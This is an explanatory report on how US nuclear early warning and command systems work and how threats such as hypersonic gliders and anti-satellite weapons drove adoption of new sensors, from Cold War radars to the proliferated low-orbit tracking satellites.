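# How New Technologies Become Essential to Nuclear Early Warning and Command Systems

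## What do nuclear warning and command systems do?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that a country's leaders use to learn what is happening, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and direct the forces that hold them. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects a missile launch or an attack in progress and reports it in time for leaders to act. The United States has published more about its system than any other nuclear state, so much of what outsiders know about NC3 comes from the American case.

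NC3 changes as adversaries' weapons change. When an adversary fields a missile that flies faster or takes a less predictable path, leaders need better information sooner, so governments add satellites, computers and data links to supply it. Some of these additions remain conveniences, but the system comes to depend on others to do its job to the required standard. A fault in one of those parts then counts as a fault in the warning or command system.

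US officials divide the work of NC3 into five functions. The list goes back at least to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007), an instruction on how to manage the system. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, spell out what each one involves:

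- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about friendly and adversary forces, from sensors, field commanders and intelligence.
- Planning is the writing and revising of plans for using nuclear weapons and keeping the forces alive.
- Decision-making covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction is the carrying out of a decision to use weapons, to stop using them or to disable them, and it includes preventing unauthorized use.
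- Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

Early warning belongs mainly to the first function, though a president facing an attack could hardly perform the third without it. Cortino and Murphy expect all five functions to become hard to tell apart in a real crisis.

The system must also ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use, whatever damage the country has suffered, and never go off by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. John Harvey, a former Pentagon nuclear official, calls the two halves positive and negative control, and both have to hold under the stress of a nuclear crisis. A measure that helps meet one half often makes the other harder to meet. An extra lock on a weapon makes a rogue launch harder, but it could also jam and block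 a launch the president has ordered. Similarly, a warning sensor sensitive enough to catch every launch will also react to more things that are not launches.

"Warning" has two meanings. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way, and it leaves only minutes to respond. Strategic warning is notice that an adversary is preparing an attack. It comes mostly from intelligence, such as reports of submarines leaving port in unusual numbers or mobile missiles leaving their garrisons, and may arrive days ahead, leaving time for diplomacy. Writers don't always keep to this distinction. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) also uses "strategic warning" for the detection of launches, which the official vocabulary puts under tactical warning.

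### From a launch to an order

Suppose a country fires an intercontinental ballistic missile at the United States. The missile's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, and a satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away can detect the infrared light from the hot exhaust.

The satellites that do this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* lists six in geosynchronous orbit, where each one watches the same region continuously. Two more active sensors are on other satellites in highly elliptical orbits, stretched paths that let them watch the far north for long periods, and two older sensors are in reserve. Each geosynchronous satellite carries two infrared sensors. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System*, one continuously scans the Earth for launches anywhere, and the other points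 at chosen areas and returns to them quickly.

*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. Many descriptions of US warning are out of date because they still list this older family of infrared satellites, which first flew in 1970. According to Albon, the Space Force was still preparing to field its new architecture in October 2026, although Saltini and colleagues had described the next generation of infrared satellites as a working constellation in 2025.

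The sensors send raw data to the ground, and the geosynchronous satellites also process some data on board and transmit the events they detect. Mission Delta 4, a Space Force unit at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, operates the system. Software on the ground compares successive readings. If a hot spot appears, brightens and moves like a rocket, the software turns it into a track, an estimate of where the object started and where it is heading. Once the engines burn out, the bright plume disappears and the satellites have much less to follow.

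By then the missile is climbing towards the view of radars on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World* lists five Upgraded Early Warning Radars, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Two other large radars add to them: PARCS in North Dakota, and Cobra Dane at the Alaskan end of the Pacific, in the Aleutian Islands. (Some current documents still use older names, such as PAVE PAWS, for radars that the Space Force has since upgraded.)

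The five upgraded radars steer their beams electronically, in millionths of a second, so a fixed antenna can follow several objects while searching for more. Computers use the tracks to work out where each missile came from and where it will land. The U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* describes the operation as semi-automatic, with trained crews as "a final check of the validity of warnings". The crews' data go to the missile warning center, the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The radars also supply data to the system that guides US missile interceptors.

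Reports from satellites and radars come together in the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, centered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a bunker in Colorado. The fullest official account of what happens there is the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters. It divides the work into four steps:

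1. Surveillance: sensors around the world detect, identify and report events.
2. Correlation: staff and computers combine those reports with one another and with intelligence.
3. Warning: automated displays show the event, and operators hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid.
4. Assessment: a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

For an attack on North America, that commander is the head of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command. According to the handbook, the head of Strategic Command validates missile warnings for other regions. The assessment combines sensor data with the commander's judgment of whether to believe them, so the president receives a person's conclusion rather than raw sensor data.

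A warning of attack reaches the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference call. Only the president can authorize nuclear use. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub for these calls, and Strategic Command runs another, the Global Operations Center, at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska.

An attack could destroy both, so the United States keeps command posts on aircraft. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry up to 111 people and serve as a substitute headquarters for the president. According to the U.S. Air Force's *E-4B*, at least one aircraft is "on alert 24 hours a day", with its crew, at one of many bases. The Department of Defense describes an E-4B as ready to take off within minutes from bases chosen at random. Both sources describe an alert on the ground, whereas Cortino and Murphy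 write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times. A ground alert protects the aircraft only if warning arrives early enough for it to get away, so even the backup for the command centers depends on the sensors that provide the warning.

If the president orders a strike, an authenticated order called an emergency action message goes out to the nuclear forces. It can travel by several routes at once. Land lines and undersea cables carry it where they survive. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, a military constellation that resists jamming and can operate through the effects of nuclear explosions, carry it to command posts and forces around the world. Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate some way below the surface, and Saltini and colleagues describe about ten fixed transmitter sites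 that continuously broadcast one-way signals to submarines.

Another aircraft, the Navy's E-6B Mercury, backs up much of this. It relays the president's orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centers, a role the military calls TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"). It also serves as a backup for Strategic Command's operations center, and its crew can launch the silo-based Minuteman III missiles if the launch centers on the ground fail.

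### Why two kinds of sensor

The satellites and radars overlap on purpose, so that two independent sources working on different physical principles can confirm an attack. The official term for this is dual phenomenology. The satellites' infrared sensors detect heat, while radars detect reflections of the radio pulses they send out. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may resemble a rocket plume in infrared, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Orbiting debris returns a radar echo but has no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect.

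Some invented numbers show how much a second type of sensor can reduce false alarms. Suppose that each day, each type has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting an attack that isn't there. If the errors are independent, the chance of both on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now add a one in 100,000 chance of a shared fault, perhaps in a computer that handles both streams of data, that makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The total rises to about eleven in a million, ten of which come from the shared fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can happen even when the sensors rely on independent physical principles, because their reports may pass through the same software, data links and displays before reaching the commander.

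Requiring two types of sensor to agree has drawbacks too. If each type detects 99 percent of real attacks, independently of the other, both will detect only about 98 percent, and an adversary who blinded one type could prevent any warning. Confirmation also takes time, because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

It therefore matters whether the two-sensor practice is a strict rule. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says more loosely that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. That wording does not forbid a commander from passing on a warning based on one sensor, presumably with less confidence. The official text is the better guide here, and under it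 dual phenomenology is an aid to judgment rather than a requirement for issuing a warning.

### A system built in pieces

The American warning and command system was built in pieces over several decades. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations around the Arctic, to watch for Soviet bombers. That same year the Soviet Union developed a missile that those radars could not detect and that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes. The Air Force responded with a new set of missile-warning radars, complete by 1961, and with infrared satellites in the 1970s. According to Cortino and Murphy, the last significant upgrade came in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration added mobile command posts and better protection against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics. Separate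 military services often built and maintained the parts for their own purposes, and Cortino and Murphy note that the result is commonly called a "patchwork".

The public record supports only a rough count of the parts: more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gave the number as 204, and the *Defense Primer* (2026), published eight months later, gives it as 250. Both editions attribute the figure to what "some estimate", and a change in how people count seems a likelier explanation than 46 new systems in that time.

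The Department of Defense expects some communications to keep working throughout a nuclear attack and others to fail for minutes or hours. It describes the architecture as having two layers. The first handles day-to-day operations and also supports other government work. The second is a "thin line" of survivable links that must keep the president, the secretary of defense and senior commanders connected whatever happens.

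Much of the equipment in both layers is old. Some of the warning radars have run since the 1970s, and the Space Force is only now planning to convert them from analog to digital. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years. The replacements are arriving piecemeal. In 2020 the Pentagon expected new aircraft under one program to replace both the E-4B and the E-6B. By January 2026 it had split the work into three parts: one aircraft to succeed the E-4B, another to take over only the relay to submarines, and a separate program for the E-6B's remaining jobs. The thin line has to stay in service throughout these changes, so engineers must fit each new part to a running system.

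## Why must warning arrive within minutes?

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. A president who wants the option of firing the US silo-based missiles before the attack destroys them has to decide well before the half hour is up. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of quick launches, worked out how that time would be used. The schedule below follows his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

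| Step | Minutes after the Russian launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile's exhaust | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews give a first judgment of whether the threat is real | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 5 |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 1 |
| The president deliberates | 10 to 17 | 7 |
| The president gives the order and proves their identity | 17 to 17.5 | 0.5 |
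| The Pentagon writes and sends the launch order | 17.5 to 20 | 2.5 |
| Missile crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 20 to 22 | 2 |
| The missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 5 |

The first Russian warheads land 27 to 30 minutes after launch. The steps before the president's deliberation take ten minutes and the steps after it take another ten, which leaves as little as seven minutes for the decision.

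The president probably has less than seven minutes to decide. Blair puts the first radar detection at 10 to 15 minutes, when the president is already deliberating. If the president wants radar to confirm what the satellites saw, two to seven minutes remain after the confirmation arrives. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes such confirmation as a condition for treating an attack as real. That is stricter than the Department of Defense's own wording. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best.

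Nobody could design a military response in the few minutes available, so the president would choose from prepared plans. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president could ask Strategic Command for an alternative if time allowed, and does not need advisers or Congress to agree before ordering a launch.

Small changes in the other steps matter a great deal. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group, published a Cold War study by the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas that allowed eleven minutes for launch crews to receive, decode and carry out an order. Blair, who did the job in the early 1970s, told the archive it took three at most. The eight-minute difference is longer than the time the president has to deliberate.

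A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time. Its flight time depends on the distance and on how flat a path it takes. If the flight took ten minutes, for example, the president's briefing on Blair's schedule would end just as the warhead landed. A 1981 Pentagon report described by the National Security Archive allowed only 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on US command and communications systems. On Blair's schedule, warning crews would not yet have given their first judgment by then. The report found that no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time, even with US forces already on high alert.

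Submarines also threaten the longer schedule. The president has seven minutes only if the president and the command posts survive to the seventeenth minute, but a submarine could hit Washington while the intercontinental missiles were still in flight. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection altogether.

Better sensors can save only a little of this time. The satellites in Blair's schedule need about a minute, so instant detection would save about a minute. Chambers and colleagues conclude that perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes in a large attack, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They put more weight on preparing the president's advisers, protecting forces and communications, and spotting an adversary's preparations before any launch.

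### Launching under attack or riding it out

The seventeen-minute deadline depends on policy. It applies to launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. (Many writers call this "launch on warning", and during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically.) The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, called a second strike. In Blair's schedule, US submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads have landed. They can wait because the attacker doesn't know where they are.

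The United States keeps launch under attack as an option without committing itself to use it. The option entered the US war plan on October 1, 1979, for Minuteman missiles only, and planners extended it to bombers and submarine missiles in the 1980s. In a directive, President Reagan said the United States would not "rely on" launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should stay uncertain about what it would do. According to Chambers and colleagues, several administrations have kept the policy of not relying on the option.

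The argument for being able to launch on warning begins with silo-based missiles, which can't hide like submarines or take off like bombers. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a paper on where to base the planned MX missile, quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's warning that year that the Soviet Union would soon be able to threaten most US silos with a fairly small part of its missile force. An attacker gains much less from hitting silos if they may be empty by the time its warheads arrive. Brown had argued in 1970, before he became secretary, that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos risky and unattractive. This ability can deter an attack even if no president intends to use it.

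A president who expected to die in the attack, or who thought the command system was about to fail, might also feel pressure to give the launch order while it could still get through. Chambers and colleagues point out that earlier warning could ease this pressure, since a few extra minutes might let the president get away from the target. Warning that makes a quick launch possible can therefore also make it safer to wait.

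Critics object that the option requires too much of the president and the warning system. A 1978 Pentagon study found that confidence in the option would require a way to pass authority quickly to a surviving, well-briefed successor if communications with the president failed. The president and every potential successor would also need to know the attack-assessment systems thoroughly. According to the study, a president could decide within minutes, but policy should not force one to. William Odom, a White House military adviser, argued in 1979 that US warning was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He added that the planned strike would largely hit Soviet silos that were already empty. These objections stemmed from the fear that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

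The need for warning within minutes depends largely on how badly the United States needs its silo-based missiles. Chambers and colleagues argue that if an attack threatened only a few of them, hundreds would remain, along with the submarines and bombers, and the president would have little reason to hurry. They think only a massive attack that looked likely to succeed would create strong pressure to launch quickly, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. They still want to keep the option of a quick launch, mainly because it complicates an adversary's planning. That is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but their reasoning implies that the United States could retaliate without launching in the first half hour.

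A state that plans to ride out an attack has a different technical problem. Its forces and a leader must survive, and communications must still connect them afterwards. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), an official history, describes how hard this proved in the 1960s. The Kennedy administration wanted a choice of limited responses instead of a single all-out strike, so it needed a command system that could keep assessing the situation and directing forces during a nuclear war. This was much harder than sending one prearranged "go code", and the command system became the greatest obstacle to the strategy.

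*MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared ways of basing the missile and found that command and communications drove the overall cost only for launch under attack. This is presumably because that option needs few new shelters or vehicles for the missiles.

Early warning remains useful to a state that intends to wait, because bombers and flying command posts need time to take off. But a false alarm does much less harm, because commanders can recall a bomber, unlike a missile. Analysts on Eisenhower's National Security Council made this point when the first US intercontinental missiles were coming into service, and they doubted that US doctrine would allow a missile launch on warning alone.

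### From Arctic radars to infrared satellites

A new weapon creates a demand for information when existing warning would come too late or miss the weapon entirely. In *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability* (APLN, 2021), Marina Favaro summarizes her study of ten technologies, which she grouped using expert assessments and machine learning. One group, which includes hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, could shorten the time for decisions. Another, made up of small satellites and AI for intelligence and surveillance, could give leaders fuller and more accurate information. Governments threatened by the first group have an obvious reason to turn to the second, and the Cold War offers a test of whether they respond this way.

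In the early 1950s the threat was Soviet bombers. According to a 1950 US estimate, the Soviet Union would be capable of a devastating attack by 1954. Wainstein and colleagues consider the US radar network of the time not much better than that of the Second World War. Civilian volunteers in the Ground Observer Corps also watched the sky, but only about 100,000 were active, and the Air Defense Command wanted 900,000. In July 1953 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, tested the defenses by sending 94 of its own bombers against them at night and in bad weather, and the exercise exposed serious weaknesses.

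Commanders needed to know about bombers while the planes were still far to the north, and to combine reports from many radars quickly. In October 1953, after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb, the government decided to build the Distant Early Warning Line and to automate much of the work. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, one of the first computer networks, provided the automation and linked the warning system to the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

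In a letter to Senator John Stennis, Defense Secretary McNamara (1961) expected two to four hours' warning of a bomber attack, enough time to ready more forces and launch the bombers in good order. A central computer now collected reports of unknown aircraft and sent the information to several command posts at once. This preparation time depended on remote radars and the machines that handled their reports.

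Soviet intercontinental missiles, which the Arctic radars could not detect, cut warning time from hours to minutes. In response, the Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, computers were to predict each missile's point of impact to within 300 miles at least 15 minutes before it landed. The data had to cross thousands of miles in seconds to be useful.

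US strategic forces soon came to rely on the new radars. McNamara told Stennis that the strategic posture was "based on" about 20 minutes of warning from BMEWS, and that the alert forces in the continental United States could react in that time. If the warning became too poor, the Air Force would have to start keeping bombers in the air. The Strategic Air Command had planned on 45 days to go to war in the late 1940s, but on 15 minutes by the start of the 1960s. Yet McNamara conceded that nobody could guarantee the radars' survival, because protecting them against attack was impractical. By 1963 the Air Force had closed many stations of the older Distant Early Warning system, and it kept the rest to watch for bombers following a missile attack.

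The BMEWS radars watched the northern approaches, so they gave no warning of missiles coming from the south, and in 1961 the United States had no system for detecting missiles launched from submarines. The Air Force proposed MIDAS, a constellation of infrared satellites that could detect the launch itself. McNamara expected it to give three to five minutes more warning than the radars, but he refused to deploy it in August 1962, even though the Soviet missile threat was growing. He judged that the satellites cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that early warning had become less important because missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack.

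Infrared satellites won approval later in the decade, once senior officials accepted that the technology could work. Around the same time, US planners began to worry that a large new Soviet missile, the SS-9, could destroy hardened silos. The Defense Support Program satellites began operating in 1971 and could give nearly 30 minutes' notice of an intercontinental attack.

After that, the technology seems to have shaped the policy. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning a hundred times as a young officer between 1972 and 1974, as the satellites were entering service. Launch on warning became a formal option in 1979. The satellites had made a quick launch look feasible, and once planners had written it into the war plan, they needed the satellites to carry it out. The 1981 finding about submarine missiles then showed that the command system was too slow and fragile for this option. That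 finding became an important motive for the Reagan administration's spending on command and communications.

### What else drove adoption

Wainstein and colleagues conclude that the US developed its warning systems entirely in reaction to the Soviet offensive capabilities that officials expected. This supports the general account, though officials were often responding to forecasts. Systems took so long to build that some were nearly obsolete before they entered service.

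According to the same history, other causes also mattered, such as the interests of the military services, though their influence is impossible to measure. General Bernard Schriever, whose Air Force command developed new systems, cited launch on warning as a reason to buy MIDAS. A witness said McNamara was furious and told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office. The Army and the Air Force also ran separate air defense networks, partly because the Army did not trust the Air Force's control system to direct its weapons.

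Domestic politics mattered too. The newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop published the results of the 1953 bomber exercise and campaigned for stronger air defense. The Institute for Defense Analyses history describes a general feeling at the time that "money was no object", and officials quickly approved the Distant Early Warning Line, SAGE and several other expensive projects. It also describes a "technological imperative" that made systems obsolete sooner.

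The evidence about industry is weaker. In its study, McDonnell Douglas judged the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible", a finding that suited supporters of quick launch, but the National Security Archive's account does not connect the study with any later decision.

Aging equipment also explains some purchases. Cortino and Murphy describe how the United States put off modernizing its nuclear command system after the Cold War, when attention moved to counterterrorism, and how the equipment aged. The country would have to replace some of that equipment now even if no adversary had built a new weapon. An adversary's influence is clearer when a new system must detect something the old one could not.

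## Why are hundreds of new satellites being added to missile warning?

The United States is building a network of several hundred satellites to detect and track missiles from low Earth orbit, where each satellite passes over a region in minutes. The program is a clear example of how adversaries' weapons create demand for new warning technology. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two threats behind it. Russia and China have demonstrated hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound and which current satellites may track poorly. Both countries are also developing counterspace weapons, which destroy, blind, jam or otherwise disrupt satellites.

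The Space Development Agency, founded in 2019 and now part of the Space Force, is buying the network, which it calls the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture. "Proliferated" means that the network has many satellites.

### What a radar can see of a glider

A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a large rocket, like a ballistic warhead. It then drops back into the upper atmosphere and glides unpowered to its target, and it can turn on the way. A ballistic warhead spends most of its flight far above the atmosphere, on an arc that computers can predict from measurements of part of it.

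The difference in height matters to a radar on the ground because the curve of the Earth hides whatever is below the horizon. When an object at height h just comes into view, the line from the radar to the object grazes the Earth's surface at the radar. That line, the Earth's radius R at the radar, and the line from the Earth's center up to the object form a right-angled triangle. The angle at the Earth's center has a cosine of R/(R + h), so the distance along the ground is:

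R × arccos(R / (R + h)), with R = 6,371 km and the angle in radians

The table shows the formula's results for a warhead near the top of its arc and for gliders at two heights. The warhead's speed is a round number for illustration, and the gliders' speeds are typical for their heights. The times are calculated as if the radar were next to the target and the object didn't slow down.

| Object | Height | Distance when it comes into view | Speed over the ground | Time left |
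|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead | 1,200 km | 3,600 km | 5 km/s | 12 minutes |
| Glider | 50 km | 800 km | 6 km/s | 2.2 minutes |
| Glider, lower down | 37 km | 690 km | 3.5 km/s | 3.3 minutes |

The last row is probably the more realistic of the two for a glider near the end of a long flight, because gliders sink as they slow down. The formula also ignores hills and the air's slight bending of radar waves, but neither changes the results much.

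A radar can also detect a glider at an altitude of 50 km over only about a twentieth of the area in which it can detect a warhead at 1,200 km. The large US warning radars stand far apart around the edges of North America and in Greenland and Britain, so a glider might steer between them.

These few minutes are too short for the launch schedule that Bruce Blair worked out, in which the steps after the president's decision take ten minutes. If the only radar that detects the glider is near its target, a president who waits for radar confirmation loses the chance to launch under attack. The president could instead act on satellite data alone or ride out the attack.

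### Would a glider attack come as a surprise?

Advocates of hypersonic weapons, and many news reports, describe them as faster than any existing missile and nearly invisible to warning systems. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) tested both claims with a computer model. Cameron Tracy was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and David Wright was at MIT.

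They based their glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and took its aerodynamic properties from analyses of its test flights. The model calculates how gravity, lift and drag affect the glider from moment to moment. For comparison, they modeled a ballistic warhead of the same weight, launched by the same rocket on two paths, the usual high arc and a flatter "depressed" one.

The glider begins its glide at about 6 km/s, roughly ten minutes after launch, and drag halves its speed over the next 6,000 km. At intercontinental range it arrives a little sooner than the warhead on the high arc but later than the one on the flatter path. A country that wanted to shorten its enemy's warning time could therefore have used ordinary ballistic missiles.

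The same drag makes the glider hot. In the model, most of the glider's upper surface is between 1,300 and 1,950 kelvin at 5.4 km/s, whereas a warhead coasting through space usually stays below 300. Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light a surface that hot would give off and compared it with what US satellites can detect. For the old Defense Support Program satellites, they used a threshold of 20 kilowatts per steradian (the power emitted in a given direction), which other researchers had inferred from the satellites' detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. A glider starting at 6 km/s stays above that threshold for 19 minutes, during which it covers about three-quarters of its maximum range.

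The present satellites, SBIRS, have a detection threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian. The glider stays brighter than that until it has slowed to 1.6 km/s and descended to an altitude of about 26 km. From there it can fly at most another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side, which leaves a possible target area about the size of Pennsylvania. An object at that altitude comes over a radar's horizon at about 575 km, so a radar near the target should detect the glider before the satellites lose it.

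The argument is strongest on launch detection. Satellites that could see a Scud will see the big rocket the glider needs. The tracking result is less certain. The 6-kilowatt figure comes from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical sensor resembling SBIRS, because the real performance is secret. The model also assumes a view from directly overhead, but satellites above the equator see the Arctic at a steep slant.

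Slower gliders are also harder for SBIRS to see, because they heat up less and are therefore dimmer. Wright and Tracy (2023) note in *Hypersonic Weapons* that the United States is now concentrating on gliders that fly below about twelve times the speed of sound, over no more than a couple of thousand kilometres. The Department of Defense, which knows what its satellites can do, maintains that they do not easily detect, identify or track the new weapons. Public evidence is not enough to determine how much of a long glide SBIRS would detect, but it indicates that an attack with no warning at all is very unlikely.

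Against a glider, the defender mainly loses the ability to predict the target. Once a ballistic missile's engines burn out, warning crews can predict from its track that it will land within a fairly small area. A glider with 5,000 km still to fly can turn by ten degrees and land about 800 km from where it was heading. Crews could report within minutes that something was coming, but might not know until late in the flight whether it was heading for missile silos, a command center or a city. The commander assessing the attack and a president choosing a response would both want to know this. To narrow down the target, crews have to track the glider throughout its flight.

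Missile defense adds to the demand for tracking because an interceptor needs a much more exact position than a warning center does. Wright and Tracy doubt that new satellites are the best way to provide this tracking. They argue that ground or ship radars can detect shorter-range gliders early enough for interceptors to engage them, and that better interceptors should come first. They cite, among other evidence, a Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships shoot down gliders without needing the satellites. This is a fair objection to buying the satellites to protect ships, but it doesn't address how the United States would work out where an intercontinental glider was going.

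### A few satellites in known positions

SBIRS relies mainly on its six geosynchronous satellites, about 36,000 km up. According to GAO, their small number makes each one a valuable target, and their fixed positions add to the danger because an adversary always knows where to find them. The Department of Defense has reported that China is developing directed-energy weapons (such as lasers), electronic warfare and other anti-satellite weapons, and officials say that Russia is rebuilding its counterspace forces.

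An attacker who disabled one of six satellites could leave a gap in the coverage of a whole region, and the United States might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. Losing one of a hundred satellites that share the same job would matter much less. Defense officials made this argument to GAO, and it holds against weapons that destroy satellites one at a time. It is weaker against a nuclear explosion in space, which could damage many low satellites at once, or an attack on the ground stations. Low orbits are also easier to reach from the ground than geosynchronous orbit.

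If maneuvering missiles were the only worry, the Pentagon might have just improved its large satellites, which it is also doing. Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), the direct successor to SBIRS, has more sensitive sensors but largely keeps the design of a few satellites in high orbits. Albon (2023), in *Congress queries Space Force plan for fewer missile warning satellites*, reported that the Space Force had decided to drop one satellite from the program and that lawmakers wanted a deeper analysis of the decision. Albon (2025), in *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, reported that the first launch had been delayed, as GAO had long predicted.

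The table gives GAO's count of the old, present and planned constellations.

| Constellation | Orbit | First launch | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program (now retired) | Geosynchronous | 1970 | More than 20 |
| SBIRS | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 2011 | 10, including sensors on other satellites |
| Next-Gen OPIR | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | Planned for 2026 | 4 |
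| Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture, first three operational batches | Low | 2025 | 616 |
| Resilient Missile Warning/Missile Tracking | Medium | Planned for 2026 | 24 to 36 |

The satellites in medium orbit, between the other two groups, belong to a separate program. Only the low-orbit network includes hundreds of satellites, and the Pentagon expects it to work alongside Next-Gen OPIR.

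### Why low orbit takes so many

A sensor 1,000 km from a glider receives about 1,300 times as much of the glider's infrared light as a sensor of the same size 36,000 km away. Satellites in low orbit can therefore be smaller and cheaper and still detect dim objects.

But each low-orbit satellite sees much less of the Earth than a geosynchronous one. The radar horizon formula also applies to a satellite looking down. From 1,000 km up, the horizon is about 3,350 km away in every direction, so the satellite sees less than 7 percent of the Earth's surface. A geosynchronous satellite sees about 42 percent.

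Each satellite's view also keeps moving. A satellite at 1,000 km circles the Earth in about 105 minutes, though contractors told GAO about 90, which fits a lower orbit. If it passes directly over a spot, it stays above that spot's horizon for nearly 18 minutes, but most passes are off to one side and shorter, and the view near the horizon is poor. GAO puts the useful time at about ten minutes. To watch the whole Earth without a break, the network needs another satellite to arrive over each place as the last one leaves. GAO cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that four geosynchronous satellites, eight in medium orbit or 72 in low orbit would give comparable coverage of the globe.

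Most of the satellites carry no missile-warning sensors, which explains much of the remaining gap between 72 and 616. The network has a Tracking Layer, which looks for missiles, and a Transport Layer, which moves data. In the original contracts for the first two operational batches, 326 of the 419 satellites belonged to the Transport Layer. They relay warnings because a satellite in low orbit is often out of sight of any ground station, and a warning that has to wait for the next station is of little use. They also carry other military traffic.

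Tracking also requires extra satellites, because a sensor in one position can measure the direction of a hot object but not its distance. Two or more satellites must observe the object from different angles to locate it in three dimensions, so the areas they watch have to overlap.

The agency also expects each satellite to last only about five years, and it intends to order a new batch, or "tranche", every two years for as long as the network exists. At that lifespan, keeping 616 satellites in orbit means replacing more than 120 a year.

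### From a hot spot to a track

The agency designed the Tracking Layer to follow a missile in several steps:

1. A wide-view infrared sensor watches a large area all the time and picks out a launch, or a hot glider, without anyone telling it where to look.
2. A processor on the satellite compares successive images and forms a two-dimensional track, which records the object's position, its motion across the view and its brightness.
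3. The satellite sends the track to the ground, either directly or through other satellites, mostly over laser links.
4. A ground center passes the two-dimensional track on to military and intelligence users, and combines tracks from several satellites into a three-dimensional one.
5. Satellites with a narrower, sharper view, which need a cue telling them where to look, follow the object more accurately. This track may be good enough to guide an interceptor.

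Processing data on board is a change from the older satellites, which send mainly raw data to the ground. A short message describing a track uses far less of the link's capacity than a stream of images. But analysts then rely on the satellite's software to pick out the right object, although the satellites will also send some raw data when the link has room.

Picking out the right object is hard from low orbit. The sensor passes quickly over the ground, sea and clouds, so they appear to move in the image too. The software has to remove this clutter without also removing a dim glider. Defense officials told GAO that finding targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the Tracking Layer. The agency replied that it had used its demonstration satellites to show several times that the software could do this with a range of targets.

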